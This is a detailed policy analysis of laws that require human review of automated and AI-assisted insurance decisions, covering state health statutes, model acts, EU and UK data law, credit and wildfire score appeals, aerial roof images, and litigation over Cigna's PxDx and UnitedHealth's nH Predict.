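| Colorado HB26-1139 | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Licensed clinician, physician or other competent regulated professional | Denial based on medical necessity |
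| Medicare Advantage rules | In force since January 2024 | Physician or other health professional with relevant expertise | Full or partial denial based on medical necessity |

Medicare Advantage is the private-insurer version of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people over 65. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* treats Medicare Advantage rules as the template for the state laws, and finds the same four features in seven states' 2026 statutes: a clinician with the final say, decisions based on the individual patient, disclosure of AI use and continuing checks on the tools. The laws are similar, but their wording differs in ways that could matter to a patient.

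California's reviewer must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. Arizona's medical director must "exercise independent medical judgment" (Arizona Legislature, 2025), but the statutory section does not list what the director must read. The Alabama Legislature's *SB63* (2026) requires a reviewer who is competent to evaluate the AI's recommendation, but does not expressly require the reviewer to evaluate it.

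The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1139* (2026) requires "human review and approval" of a denial and a check of the plan's terms of coverage. A Colorado clinician may therefore approve a denial that software has drafted, while a California clinician must make the determination. Approving a draft is easier to do badly than making the determination.

The rules on data differ too. California prohibits decisions based "solely on a group dataset", according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*, and Colorado's wording is similar. Alabama leaves out "solely". Any model trained on past patients relies on group data in some sense, so a literal reading would exclude most machine learning. The rules are more likely meant for tools that estimate the length of a patient's nursing home stay from other people's stays and ignore how the patient is recovering.

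An earlier version of Arizona's law, the Arizona House of Representatives' *House Bill 2175* (2025), would have banned the use of AI to deny care on medical grounds. The enacted sections do not mention AI, but they prohibit the medical director from relying solely on recommendations "from any other source".

The enacted text is weaker in one respect, because it lets a model recommend a denial. But it also covers recommendations from a junior employee, an outside contractor or a spreadsheet, and it avoids disputes over whether a program counts as AI. It may also last longer. The Trump administration wants Congress to override "cumbersome" state AI laws, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), and a statute about doctors' duties is a less obvious target.

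Regulators get more information from these laws than patients do. Colorado will require audit logs, and insurers must tell state agencies where in the process they use AI and whether a person must approve a denial. Texas lets its commissioner inspect an automated system at any time. Arizona no longer requires the medical director to sign a denial, but insurers must record who was responsible, according to ResourcePro's *Arizona Clarifies 2025 Health Insurance Denial Rules*. The patient's provider still receives specific reasons for the denial.

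Alabama's act requires insurers to disclose AI use in their policies and procedures, which few patients will read. An insurer can meet the act's requirements through a representative's attestation, which may rest on "reasonable reliance" on its vendors. Fines apply only to repeat violations that amount to a business pattern, and cannot exceed $5,000. The state can also suspend the insurer's licence, a much more serious penalty, but a regulator will rarely want to do so. Utah goes further on disclosure by requiring insurers to inform each enrollee of AI use, according to KFF.

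### Employer plans and Connecticut's state plans

Many people with American health insurance get no protection from these state laws. When a private employer pays its workers' medical costs itself and hires an insurer only to run the plan, a federal statute called ERISA generally displaces state insurance law, so two patients with the same insurer can have different rights. KFF reports that most workers with employer coverage are in such plans.

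ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of claims, but federal regulators have not yet issued guidance on what that means for AI. The Labor Department sued one large plan administrator for denying claims in bulk without assessing whether each treatment was medically necessary. KFF notes that the allegations did not necessarily involve AI. The case ended in a settlement that included a fund for the affected patients, so no court ruled on what "full and fair" requires.

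Connecticut has started with the plans it runs itself. On 16 September 2026, the state announced AI rules for the State Employee Health Plan and the Partnership Plan for municipalities, which together have more than 270,000 members (Udoma, 2026, *CT regulates the use of AI in state health plans*). The timing makes sense because the Connecticut Office of the State Comptroller (2026) had announced in February that its claims administrator, Anthem, would "reestablish utilization management services" for the plans.

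A state that pays for its employees' care has leverage over the company it hires, and a large private employer could put similar terms in its own contract. Golvala (2026) reports in *CT announces AI regulations for state employee health plans* that Comptroller Sean Scanlon wants lawmakers to enact similar rules for all state-regulated plans. Even if they did, ERISA would probably keep the rules from covering workers whose private employers fund their own plans.

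### NCOIL's draft and Florida's bill

Outside health insurance, the main American texts are proposals. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would require a "qualified human professional" to make every decision to deny all or part of a claim, in any line of insurance. NCOIL's committee discussed the draft in November 2025 without voting on it.

Its sponsor, New York Assemblyman Erik Dilan, based it on a Florida bill. The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) is a later version of that bill and covers workers' compensation, health maintenance organizations and other insurers. It would take effect on 1 July 2026, but its enactment is unconfirmed, so its terms are best read as a proposal.

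Both texts define the qualified person as someone with the legal power to adjust or deny the claim. Neither requires particular expertise, so an adjuster who knows little about roofs would qualify to reject a roof claim.

Both texts describe the adjuster's work in more detail than most of the health statutes do. The adjuster must analyse the facts and the policy independently of the AI system and check the accuracy of its output. For a roof claim, the adjuster could read the policy and the roofer's invoice and form a view before opening the model's estimate, though neither text requires that order. Whether such a review changes outcomes depends on how people behave when a model has already given an answer.

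NCOIL's duties apply before a person determines "whether to adjust or deny a claim", while Florida's version applies them only before the insurer reduces or denies a payment. The difference could be expensive, because NCOIL's wording, read literally, also covers claims the insurer goes on to pay. The insurer cannot know the outcome in advance, so a $300 windscreen claim that software now pays in seconds might have to wait for an adjuster.

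Both require insurers to record who decided, when and on what basis, including any information the AI system supplied. The time of the decision may be the most useful entry, because an insurer would find it hard to explain to an examiner why one adjuster made forty denials in the same minute.

Florida's denial letter would also include contact details, an identifier in place of the adjuster's name, and a statement that AI was not the sole basis for the decision. The statement would probably be the same in every letter, so the customer would learn nothing from it about the claim. The contact details could help much more if someone with authority answers.

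### The European approach

The American statutes require a person to decide before a model's result can lead to a denial, while European data protection law relies more on the customer asking for human intervention afterwards.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on them. An insurer may still automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it or if the customer explicitly consents. If the insurer relies on contract or consent, it must let the customer obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to health data.

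The UK loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new provisions, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, have applied since 5 February 2026. A motor insurer may now generally let software alone refuse a claim if it informs the customer and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for health data and other sensitive information. A decision counts as solely automated if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in it.

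An Arizona patient should get a doctor's review without having to complain, but a British motorist may get no human review unless they do. However, the European rights apply to every line of insurance and can extend to prices and refusals of cover as well as claims.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that a person can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The design must therefore allow for an override, a bypass and a model stop, but the article does not require a person to make each decision.

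Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a narrow scope in private insurance. The Act's high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but not claims handling, or home or motor insurance. Article 14 was due to apply to the listed systems from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone that to 2 December 2027.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a model recommends ending a patient's nursing home stay after 14 days, and a doctor agrees within seconds. In Colorado, the insurer could argue that the doctor reviewed and approved the denial. In Arizona, the doctor would have to show independent judgment, which is hard to believe after a few seconds of review. Texas has the strictest wording. It bars an automated system from making an adverse determination even "partly", though whether a recommendation counts as partly making the decision is still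 open to argument.

Under federal guidance for Medicare Advantage, an insurer may use software to help predict the length of a stay, but the prediction alone cannot justify ending it. The insurer has to look at the patient's current condition.

EU law on automated decisions also covers some recommendations. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a loan applicant who was turned down after a low score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor's score that an insurer follows almost every time, even if an employee signs the denial letter.

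An insurer can comply with a ban on automated denials and still leave a patient without care by not answering the request. California and Alabama include delay in their rules. But Alabama's act covers "a determination to deny, delay, or modify", and a request can sit in a queue without anyone making a determination.

Deadlines do more to prevent delay. California gives insurers five business days to decide an ordinary request, but the period starts only when they have the information they reasonably need. A program that automatically asks for more records can therefore postpone the deadline. Medicare Advantage has a better rule, because a missed deadline counts as a denial, which the patient can appeal.

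Requiring a person to sign denials does little to help patients who are still waiting for a decision. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, is testing AI in prior authorization for certain services in six states. In *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026), doctors and patients describe the trial as "horrendous" and full of red tape.

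A partial payment may not count as a denial. If a roofer quotes $18,000 for storm damage and the insurer pays a model's estimate of $11,000, the homeowner sees a denial of $7,000. The insurer may say that it has paid the claim in full and valued it differently. On that view, NCOIL's rule on denials would not apply. Florida's bill expressly covers a decision to "reduce a claim payment", but if the model's figure is the insurer's first, there is arguably no payment to reduce. A clearer rule would require a person to decide whenever the insurer offers less than the customer has claimed.

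Health law handles partial denials better. If a doctor requests 20 days of rehabilitation and the insurer approves ten, California and Alabama treat the change as a modification, which a clinician must decide. Medicare Advantage also requires expert review of partial denials. Colorado's act refers only to a "denial", so a patient there would have to argue that the insurer has denied the other ten days.

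Suppose a model flags a car theft claim as suspicious, and the insurer's investigators take six weeks to clear it. The driver has no car in the meantime, but the insurer has not denied or reduced the claim, so NCOIL's draft and Florida's bill would not require a person to review the flag. California's and Alabama's rules on delay concern medical necessity, and Texas expressly allows automated systems to detect fraud.

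In Europe, the driver could argue that the flag is itself a decision with a significant effect, though the insurer would reply that the flag only started an investigation. Otherwise the driver depends on general laws that require insurers to handle claims promptly, which usually allow extra time for an investigation. Human-decision laws help less here than in the other three cases. A suitable rule might require an investigator to confirm the flag within a few days or release the claim.

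### Does existing law already cover this?

At the November meeting, Matt Overturf of the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies, which represents property and casualty insurers, called a model law "premature and unnecessary". He said existing law applies whatever tool an insurer uses, which is also the starting point of the NAIC's bulletin, and he wanted lawmakers to act only once they find a gap. Miranda Motter of America's Health Insurance Plans, the health insurers' trade group, said health insurers do not use AI to deny prior authorizations that raise clinical issues.

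They have a point about health insurance. Even before SB 1120, California law left questions of medical necessity to licensed clinicians, according to a California Assembly analysis. But if insurers already leave clinical denials to clinicians, a law requiring it should change little for them. Unlike a voluntary pledge, it would also bind an insurer that later wanted to stop doing so.

The argument is weaker for property insurance. Dilan asked whether people still look at nearly every aspect of insurers' work, and Overturf replied, "I would imagine so in some way, shape, or form." Representative Matt Lehman of Indiana described an insurance agent whose quote stopped halfway because the home was ineligible, with "AI and other factors" as the only explanation. Overturf answered that a human underwriter would have applied the same guidelines and reached the same result more slowly. That may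 be true, but the agent could not check whether it was.

Existing law also depends on someone noticing a bad decision. Wieske estimated that a state insurance department receives roughly 11,000 complaints a year, while the industry processes about three billion health claims. Most wrong denials will never reach a regulator as complaints. A rule that a named person must decide and leave a record gives examiners something to check in files nobody complained about.

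Wieske's own objection was more practical. Software already processes more than 90% of claims in much of health insurance, and some automatic denials require little judgment, such as those for a bill the insurer has already paid or a claim above the policy's limit. Wieske argued that having a person review these denials would add cost without much benefit, and that the reviewer might simply close the file as the software suggested.

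Having a person check these denials may cost less than it sounds. If 1% of those three billion claims are automatic denials of this kind, checking all 30 million at two minutes each would take a million hours a year, or about 500 full-time workers across the country. If 10% are, it would take about 5,000 workers. Whether the checks are worth paying for depends on how often the simple rules are wrong.

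Automated denials are sometimes wrong. A doctor may X-ray a broken wrist, set it, and X-ray it again the same afternoon. The bills for the two X-rays can have the same date, doctor and procedure code, so software may reject the second as a duplicate. A person has to review the claim to catch the mistake, but the review doesn't require clinical judgment.

For denials like this one, Senator George Lang of Ohio suggested a less demanding rule at the same meeting. The AI could decide, as long as the customer was told that it had and how to reach a person. UK law now requires something close to this. The rule suits a patient who knows there were two X-rays, but it would work less well for one who cannot tell whether the insurer's medical reason is sound.

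## Correcting prices and eligibility decisions

Laws that require a person to make the decision mostly concern claims and medical care. American law tends instead to limit how employees may change prices. An insurer generally has to charge the filed rate even when someone at the company thinks the result is unfair.

California's wildfire pricing regulation, in the California Office of Administrative Law's *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action* (2022), requires an insurer to file a new application and wait for approval if it adds a factor to its approved rating plan or changes an algorithm in it. An underwriter who took $200 off one premium out of sympathy would be using an unapproved plan.

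The other reason is equal treatment. State laws prohibit unfair discrimination, which in insurance usually means charging different prices to people who present the same risk. Suppose two neighbours own identical houses and each pay $1,235. If one phones to complain and an employee cuts their premium to $1,100, the other neighbour pays $135 more for the same risk.

Underwriters usually have more discretion over eligibility than over prices, because an insurer's guidelines on whom to accept or renew often leave some cases to their judgment. They still have to treat similar customers alike.

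### Lawful ways to change the result

The safest way to correct a price or eligibility decision is to correct the input that was wrong. The $1,235 premium in the earlier pricing example includes a factor of 1.30 for an old roof. If the roof is actually new, and the filed factor for a new roof is 1.00, the premium falls to $950. The employee has changed only the recorded age of the roof, and anyone else with a new roof would get the same factor.

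An insurer can also write an exception into its filed rules, such as ignoring credit damage caused by identity theft. Or it can move the customer to another pricing tier, or to a sister company with different filed rates, if the customer meets stated criteria such as three years without a claim, since without stated criteria the move is a private discount.

If the rule itself is wrong, the insurer has to change the filing. This helps every affected customer, but it can take months, which is too late to help someone whose policy renews next week.

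An underwriter who thinks the 1.30 factor is too harsh may be tempted to record a newer roof than the house has. The price then looks fair, but an adjuster may rely on the false record after the next storm.

### Errors in credit reports and other consumer data

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) is the main federal law on correcting inputs. It covers consumer reports, which are files that companies compile about individuals and sell to lenders, insurers and others. These include credit reports, the best-known kind, and many databases of past insurance claims.

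When an insurer refuses cover or charges more, even partly because of a consumer report, it must notify the consumer. The notice names the agency that supplied the report and explains the consumer's rights to get a free copy and dispute errors. If the consumer disputes something, the agency must investigate, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete anything it finds wrong or cannot verify.

Some customers who overpay because of an error in their credit report never get the notice. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that a new customer's price counts as an increase only if it is higher than the insurer would have charged without considering credit. Suppose the price without credit is $1,000 and an accurate report would lower it to $800, but an error leaves it at $950. The customer overpays by $150 and has no right to a notice.

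Correcting a credit report doesn't automatically correct the premium. In states that adopt it, NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Use of Credit Information in Personal Insurance* (2025) requires the insurer to reassess and re-price the policy within 30 days of learning that a dispute succeeded. The insurer must also refund any overpayment for the last 12 months or the policy period, whichever is shorter. A driver on six-month policies who has overpaid by $20 a month for three years might get back $120 of the $720. The duty applies only to current policyholders, so an applicant whom the insurer turned away has to apply again.

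The agency and the insurer each have 30 days, and the combined 60 days is longer than many notice periods. According to the Alaska Department of Commerce, an insurer that reconsiders a case while the dispute is still open must underwrite it without credit information, which is a sensible way to handle the delay.

The model act also covers missing scores. An insurer that cannot calculate a score may treat the customer as neutral or leave credit out of the decision. It needs the regulator's approval to do anything else, including storing the missing score as a zero.

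Its rule on explanations is weaker. Insurers must give up to four main reasons for an adverse result, and "poor credit history" is too vague to count. But insurers automatically comply if they use the standard phrases supplied by credit agencies, even if those phrases do little to help the consumer find the mistake.

### Accurate credit data after a crisis

Sometimes a credit report has no errors to correct, but the price still seems unfair. Someone who has always paid on time loses a job, falls behind on a credit card for four months and then gets a higher quote for car insurance.

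For these cases, the model act requires insurers to make "reasonable exceptions" when *extraordinary life circumstances* have directly affected a person's credit. The list covers:

- a catastrophe declared by the government
- serious illness or injury, including a close relative's
- the death of a spouse, child or parent
- divorce, or an interruption in support payments
- identity theft
- involuntary job loss lasting at least three months
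- military deployment overseas

Insurers may add other events. The consumer must ask in writing, and the insurer may demand proof of both the event and its effect on the person's credit. The insurer may refuse requests that arrive more than 60 days after the application or renewal. It must tell consumers that exceptions exist and answer within 30 days, but the 30 days start only when it has "sufficient documentation". Insurers can therefore delay in the same way as they can under California's deadline for prior authorization.

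The act also protects insurers from being charged with breaking the rules on rates and rate filings when they grant an exception. This lets an employee override a filed price in an individual case. In 2021, supporters of a similar bill in Washington state testified that insurers there would face penalties for granting such exceptions (Washington State Legislature, *House Bill Report HB 1351*, 2021).

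The model act does not define a "reasonable" exception, so an insurer could presumably offer very little. Connecticut, however, requires an insurer granting an exception to either ignore the affected credit information or treat the person's credit as neutral or better, according to a report by the Connecticut General Assembly (2025). Suppose a driver's base premium is $1,200 and the credit factor rises from 0.85 to 1.25 after a layoff, increasing the premium from $1,020 to $1,500. Treating the driver's credit as neutral would lower the premium to $1,200, removing $300 of the $480 increase.

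Published figures on how many people request or receive an exception are hard to find, even though the idea dates back to at least 2006. That year, NCOIL's lawmakers added it to the model act as a drafting note, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NCOIL Puts Extraordinary Event in Credit Model* (2006). Opponents of another Washington bill, including staff of the state's insurance commissioner, said it was hard to determine whether the model had been effective elsewhere, according to the Washington State Legislature's *SB 5879* (2022). A year later the commissioner's office was still asking how long relief lasts and whether some companies handle requests better than others.

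Many people do not know that credit affects the price of insurance, so they are unlikely to request an exception. A low number of requests would be a poor measure of how many people qualify.

### Challenging a wildfire score

A wildfire risk model scores a house on features such as nearby vegetation, the slope of the land and the roof. California homeowners have had a right to challenge the score since October 2022, and the Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 25-1182* (2025) created a similar right from 1 July 2026.

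| | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| Uses of the score covered | Pricing | Pricing, underwriting and non-renewal |
| Who may appeal | Anyone who disagrees with the score | Someone with an inaccurate score or discount who provides evidence of mitigation |
| Insurer must acknowledge within | 10 calendar days | 10 calendar days |
| Insurer must decide within | 30 calendar days of receipt | 30 calendar days of receipt |
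| What the insurer must explain about the score | Range of possible scores, the home's position in it, the features responsible and the effect on the premium | Range of possible scores, the home's position in it and the main features responsible |
| What the insurer must explain about mitigation | Measures that would lower the score, and the saving from each | Effect of each measure on the score, with discount amounts on the insurer's website |
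| Public access to the model | Yes | No, it is a trade secret |

*Mitigation* means work that lowers the risk of fire damage, such as clearing brush or fitting vents that keep out embers.

California's right to appeal is broader in that it covers model errors unrelated to mitigation. If the model places a house on the wrong side of a canyon, a Californian can appeal by saying so, even over the phone. A Coloradan in the same position has no mitigation to prove and, on a literal reading of the act, may have no right to appeal. Colorado also defines mitigation on a property by reference to a certificate from a recognised programme, so a photograph of cleared brush may not be enough.

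Colorado covers more decisions than California. Consumer groups including Consumer Watchdog (2021) wanted California's appeal right to extend to scores that insurers use for eligibility and non-renewal, but the final regulation covers only scores used in pricing. Californians therefore cannot use it to appeal a score that their insurer uses only to decide whom to drop.

A successful appeal fits within the filed-rate system because it changes the score, and the insurer then applies the filed rule to the new score to get a new price. The California Department of Insurance's *FAQ Mitigation in Rating Plans and Wildfire Risk Models Regulation* says that an insurer may need to adjust a score directly after an appeal.

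The deadlines leave little time before a renewal. A California insurer must provide the score at least 45 days before renewal. If a homeowner appeals through a broker on day 7, the broker has five days to pass the appeal on and the insurer has 30 days to decide. The answer can arrive on day 42, with three days left to find another insurer. Appealing directly saves up to five days. Before a non-renewal, the score must arrive at least 75 days ahead, so the same appeal would leave about a month.

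Both states require a written "reconsideration and decision", but neither requires a new inspection or specifies who must reconsider, so an insurer could run the same data through the same model and confirm the score. California also requires the insurer to tell the homeowner how to contact the regulator, which can ask for the file.

### From the roofer's receipt to renewed cover

The homeowner with the repaired roof can only ask the insurer to look again in Massachusetts, but would have a much better chance of keeping the policy in Indiana. Since 1 July 2026, the Indiana Code (2026) has required an insurer that drops a policy solely because of aerial images to provide a contact point, accept proof of repairs and use it in its decision. The insurer must also have an appeal process for errors and give the owner at least 60 days to fix the problem. If the owner proves that the roof is sound,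 the insurer must offer to renew unless it has an unrelated reason not to.

Because of the word "solely", an insurer that cites both the photograph and the roof's age may avoid these duties. The Indiana section also sets no deadline for the insurer's answer, though the state's insurance department still has to write detailed rules. NCOIL's *Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2026), a May draft, uses nearly the same text.

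Georgia's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Rabb (2026) reports in *Georgia's 'Strongest Insurance Bill' Kicks in Jan. 1 With Changes on Images* that the law requires insurers to supply date-stamped images or explain how to see them, explain how to appeal, and allow 60 days for repairs. The images must be less than 12 months old, compared with 24 months in Indiana.

Neither limit would exclude the homeowner's April photograph. In a column that Rabb quotes, David Tobias of Nearmap, which sells aerial images to insurers, warns that a recent enough image "may predate a completed repair". Nearmap asked for a tighter age limit in its *Comments on the NCOIL Model Act Regarding Insurers' Use of Aerial Images* (2026). It has a commercial interest in a tighter limit, but it is right that a recent image can miss a repair.

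If the receipt doesn't settle the matter, someone has to look at the roof. Pennsylvania's regulator considers it "prudent" to inspect in person unless the image shows clear and material damage, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Drone footage of roofs isn't enough to justify dropping home policies*. Its commissioner had seen some images that barely showed the house.

A California law signed in September will go further in January 2028 (GovBuddy, *SB 1301*, 2026). In a dispute over the property's condition, a homeowner may request an on-site inspection, though the relevant section does not expressly require the insurer to agree. The insurer must acknowledge a dispute within 10 days and decide in writing within another 30. An owner who makes repairs according to the insurer's instructions qualifies for renewal once the insurer has verified them.

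This timetable is workable in California because insurers there will have to give 90 days' notice of non-renewal. If the homeowner sends the receipt on day 10, the decision is due by day 50, with 40 days of cover left. In Massachusetts, where the minimum notice is 45 days, a decision on the same timetable could be due five days after the policy ended.

California insurers will also have to report how many owners sent evidence of repairs and whether it led to renewal. The state will publish combined figures from September 2029, which should show how often such evidence leads to renewal. There is no easy way to tell how often the credit exceptions work.

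### Sound roofs and unnecessary repairs

Some owners get a notice about a roof that is in good condition. Giving them time to fix it can do harm, because they may pay for work the roof doesn't need. United Policyholders' *Roof wars* reports that Ellen Ramirez replaced a roof for fear of losing coverage, even though a contractor had said it would last another five years. An asphalt roof typically costs $13,000 to $24,000, according to the InsuranceNewsNet article on Pennsylvania.

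These owners need to see the insurer's evidence and have a quick way to show that the model is wrong. InsuranceNewsNet's *In Texas, insurers are watching your home from above* describes a homeowner near Galveston, Texas, who repeatedly asked State Farm for its pictures and report after a roofer said the roof needed only a scrub. State Farm replied that it did not have to provide inspection reports, and relented only after the state got involved. In California, State Farm renewed another homeowner's policy after the owner contacted a television station, according to United Policyholders' *State Farm reverses course, renews OC homeowner's policy*. Owners in the same situation who didn't think to call a regulator or a reporter could have lost their cover.

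Clear standards prevent some of these disputes. The Connecticut Insurance Department's *Consumer Advisory* (2026) tells insurers not to drop a home over streaks or discoloration, and to have evidence of real damage that makes a claim more likely. California's new law will stop insurers from refusing a home solely because of the roof's age if an independent inspection finds that the roof has at least five years of life left. The owner must pay for the inspection, which costs far less than a new roof.

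### When the vendor's file stays wrong

If the insurer accepts the receipt, corrects its own record and renews the policy, the image vendor's file may still show a damaged roof. The duties in Indiana's section apply to the insurer. The section does not require the insurer to tell the vendor about the repair, or the vendor to correct anything.

The homeowner may not notice the old result until they next look for cheaper cover, when a second insurer buys it and declines to quote. Indiana's rules cover only non-renewals, so they give the homeowner, now an applicant, no right to see the image or appeal. If five of the eight insurers the homeowner tries use the same vendor, the homeowner may have to dispute the same photograph five times.

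Credit reporting handles corrections better because a consumer can correct the file at its source, and later buyers of the report should then get the corrected version. It is debatable whether a roof score counts as a consumer report under the FCRA. The act covers certain information about a person, and a vendor can argue that a photograph describes a building.

In July 2026 the NAIC released a draft framework for broader oversight of vendors, the *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026). Its first phase covers data and models for property and casualty pricing and underwriting. The framework is meant partly to help states check that insurers use vendors' products lawfully. Homeowners would benefit more if insurers had to pass each confirmed correction to the vendor, and the vendor had to attach it to the file until a newer photograph replaced the old one.

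Until then, the homeowner should ask the insurer for a letter confirming that it has accepted the repair. Another insurer would not be bound by the letter, but its underwriter would have a good reason to question the vendor's result.

### The slower route in life insurance

Life insurers use *accelerated underwriting* to approve some applicants within days or minutes, without a medical examination. A model relies on data such as prescription records and, at some companies, credit activity. Insurers said in an older press report, reproduced in United Policyholders' *New York Regulator Seeks Details From Life Insurers Using Algorithms*, that they sent applicants back to the conventional process if this data raised a problem.

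This is a good default outcome. The model can grant fast approval, but an applicant it refuses only moves to *full underwriting*, where an underwriter may consider an examination, blood tests and doctors' records. An applicant whom the model misjudged because of an unusual address history can still get cover at the ordinary price.

But the slower route can take weeks, and an applicant who dies in the meantime may leave a family without a payout. Some people give up when they learn that they need a blood test. If 400 of 1,000 applicants go to full underwriting and a tenth of them drop out, 40 people end up without a policy, and an insurer that counts only refusals would miss them.

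A data error can also affect both the model's decision and the underwriter's review. Suppose a pharmacy has recorded a heart drug under the wrong patient's name. The model refuses fast approval, and the underwriter finds the same entry in the file. A medical examination may not disprove the entry, since a well-controlled heart condition can be hard to detect. The applicant needs to know which record caused the problem and get it corrected. NAIC (2024) guidance suggests that regulators ask life insurers what outside data they use and how they check its accuracy. It would also help to ask how many applicants the fast process turns away and how many of those later get a policy.

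### Equal treatment and individual exceptions

The dispute over Washington's credit bills is about how far an insurer should depart from its rules for one person. Supporters said that exceptions would let an agent "go to bat for a customer", according to the Washington State Legislature's *House Bill Report HB 1811* (2023), but a customer who buys online has no agent to do this. The commissioner's office objected that two people with the same risk could pay different prices at the insurer's discretion, and contrasted this with a discount.

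The objection has merit. Filed rates protect people who never complain, and discretion tends to favor people who are persistent or well connected. Discretion can also let bias into the decision. An insurer that quietly satisfies each person who complains about a bad rule has less reason to change it for everyone else.

Refusing all exceptions is also unfair. Two drivers may have the same credit score when one has ignored bills for years and the other's spouse has just died. Treating them alike assumes the score means the same thing for both, which is the point in dispute.

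Correcting a fact avoids most of this conflict, so insurers should make corrections as easy as possible. For exceptions, Connecticut's approach seems the best compromise. It lists the qualifying events and sets the minimum relief, so an exception works more like a discount, although people still have to ask for it. Any fixed list will leave someone out, such as a self-employed roofer whose business fails when the list covers only the loss of a job. An insurer can grant that exception if it records the reason, looks for other customers with the same facts, and adds the event to its filed rules if such cases recur.

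## How well human reviewers correct wrong results

Rights to a human decision, an appeal or an exception protect consumers only as well as the reviewer can tell a wrong result from a right one. Insurers point to their human reviewers when lawmakers propose limits on AI. Responding to a Connecticut bill that would have barred health insurers from using AI to decide on care, Susan Halpin of the Connecticut Association of Health Plans said that all carriers rely on a "Human-in-the-Loop" for critical decisions, according to *CT bill would prohibit AI use by health insurers* (Villalonga-Vivoni, 2025).

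Insurers rarely publish how often their reviewers correct wrong results (*q* in the referral formula) or change right ones to wrong ones (*r*). The available evidence comes from two lawsuits, one audit of underwriters, and studies of people in other jobs who review a model's output.

### Cigna's PxDx

ProPublica and The Capitol Forum, a news service, investigated PxDx using Cigna's internal records and interviews with former employees. The records showed that one medical director had denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, which is about 40 hours of work at the average of 1.2 seconds each. A former Cigna doctor said, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at ..."

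The savings depended on that speed. Former executives said an ordinary denial could cost a few hundred dollars to process, because a nurse screened the claim and a doctor reviewed it. It made more sense to pay cheap claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list, and estimated that it would deny more than 17,800 extra claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is roughly $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost.

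In one patient's case, a second Cigna doctor failed to correct a wrong refusal. Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. The second doctor apparently had the records that the first never opened, but upheld the refusal because they showed no earlier deficiency, although doctors use the test to find one. Seven months after van Terheyden had the test, an independent reviewer who read his medical record found it justified.

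Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to pay for routine screenings faster. It also said the reviews happen after treatment and so never deny anyone care. The records do not show how many denials were wrong. Some were presumably right, since a test ordered for the wrong condition may deserve a denial even if nobody reads the file.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case go ahead. A judge at this stage assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a breach of the law, so the order does not find that Cigna's doctors failed to review claims. The judge reasoned that, if the allegations are true, the algorithm made the denials, and doctors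 working at the alleged speed cannot even oversee it. According to Courthouse News, the judge also thought it "conflicts with the plain language of the plan" to treat a denial as a doctor's decision because a medical director "pushes the button".

The judge did look at evidence on one question, and agreed with Cigna that three of the six plaintiffs had not been through PxDx. A Cigna medical officer declared that every PxDx denial comes with a separate letter and that these three had received none. The plaintiffs offered no evidence to the contrary. Patients evidently find it hard to tell which process was used to deny their claims.

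The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend them, but let two other kinds of claims proceed. One kind concerns Cigna's duty to run the plans in members' interests, and the other falls under California's unfair competition law. Cigna had argued that ERISA, the federal law on employer plans, expressly displaced the state-law claims. The judge disagreed, because a rule that only a clinician may find care unnecessary is a form of insurance regulation, which ERISA leaves to the states.

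In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and denied that its decisions on these claims violated ERISA. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) shows that in August two plaintiffs remained, lawyers were still questioning Cigna's witnesses, and a parallel case was under way in Connecticut. The court had set the California trial for November 2027.

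### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The Cigna case is about doctors who allegedly did not review the claims. The case about nH Predict, the length-of-stay model, is more about whether reviewers were free to disagree with the model.

The plaintiffs, Medicare Advantage members and representatives of members' estates and trusts, allege that UnitedHealth used the model in place of doctors to cut off cover. They also allege that the company knows the model "has a 90% error rate", according to Mealey's *Magistrate Rules On Discovery Motion In Suit Alleging Insurer Illegally Employs AI* (2026). The complaint's figure comes from denials that patients appealed. Few patients appeal, and those who do probably have stronger cases than the rest, so the figure is not the model's error rate.

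UnitedHealth Group gives a very different account in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and other licensed professionals. They can approve care but not deny it. If they cannot establish that a stay is necessary, they refer the case to one of about 122 medical directors, all physicians, who decide using Medicare's criteria "without relying on nH Predict". New medical directors get eight to twelve weeks of training.

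Even on this account, the model has some influence on when a patient's case is reviewed. Coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs the facility, though the company says the schedule is ultimately up to them. If the model predicts a 14-day stay for one patient and a 25-day stay for another with the same needs, the first may be reviewed on day 12 and the second on day 22. A doctor would then decide the first patient's case earlier because of the prediction, even without seeing it.

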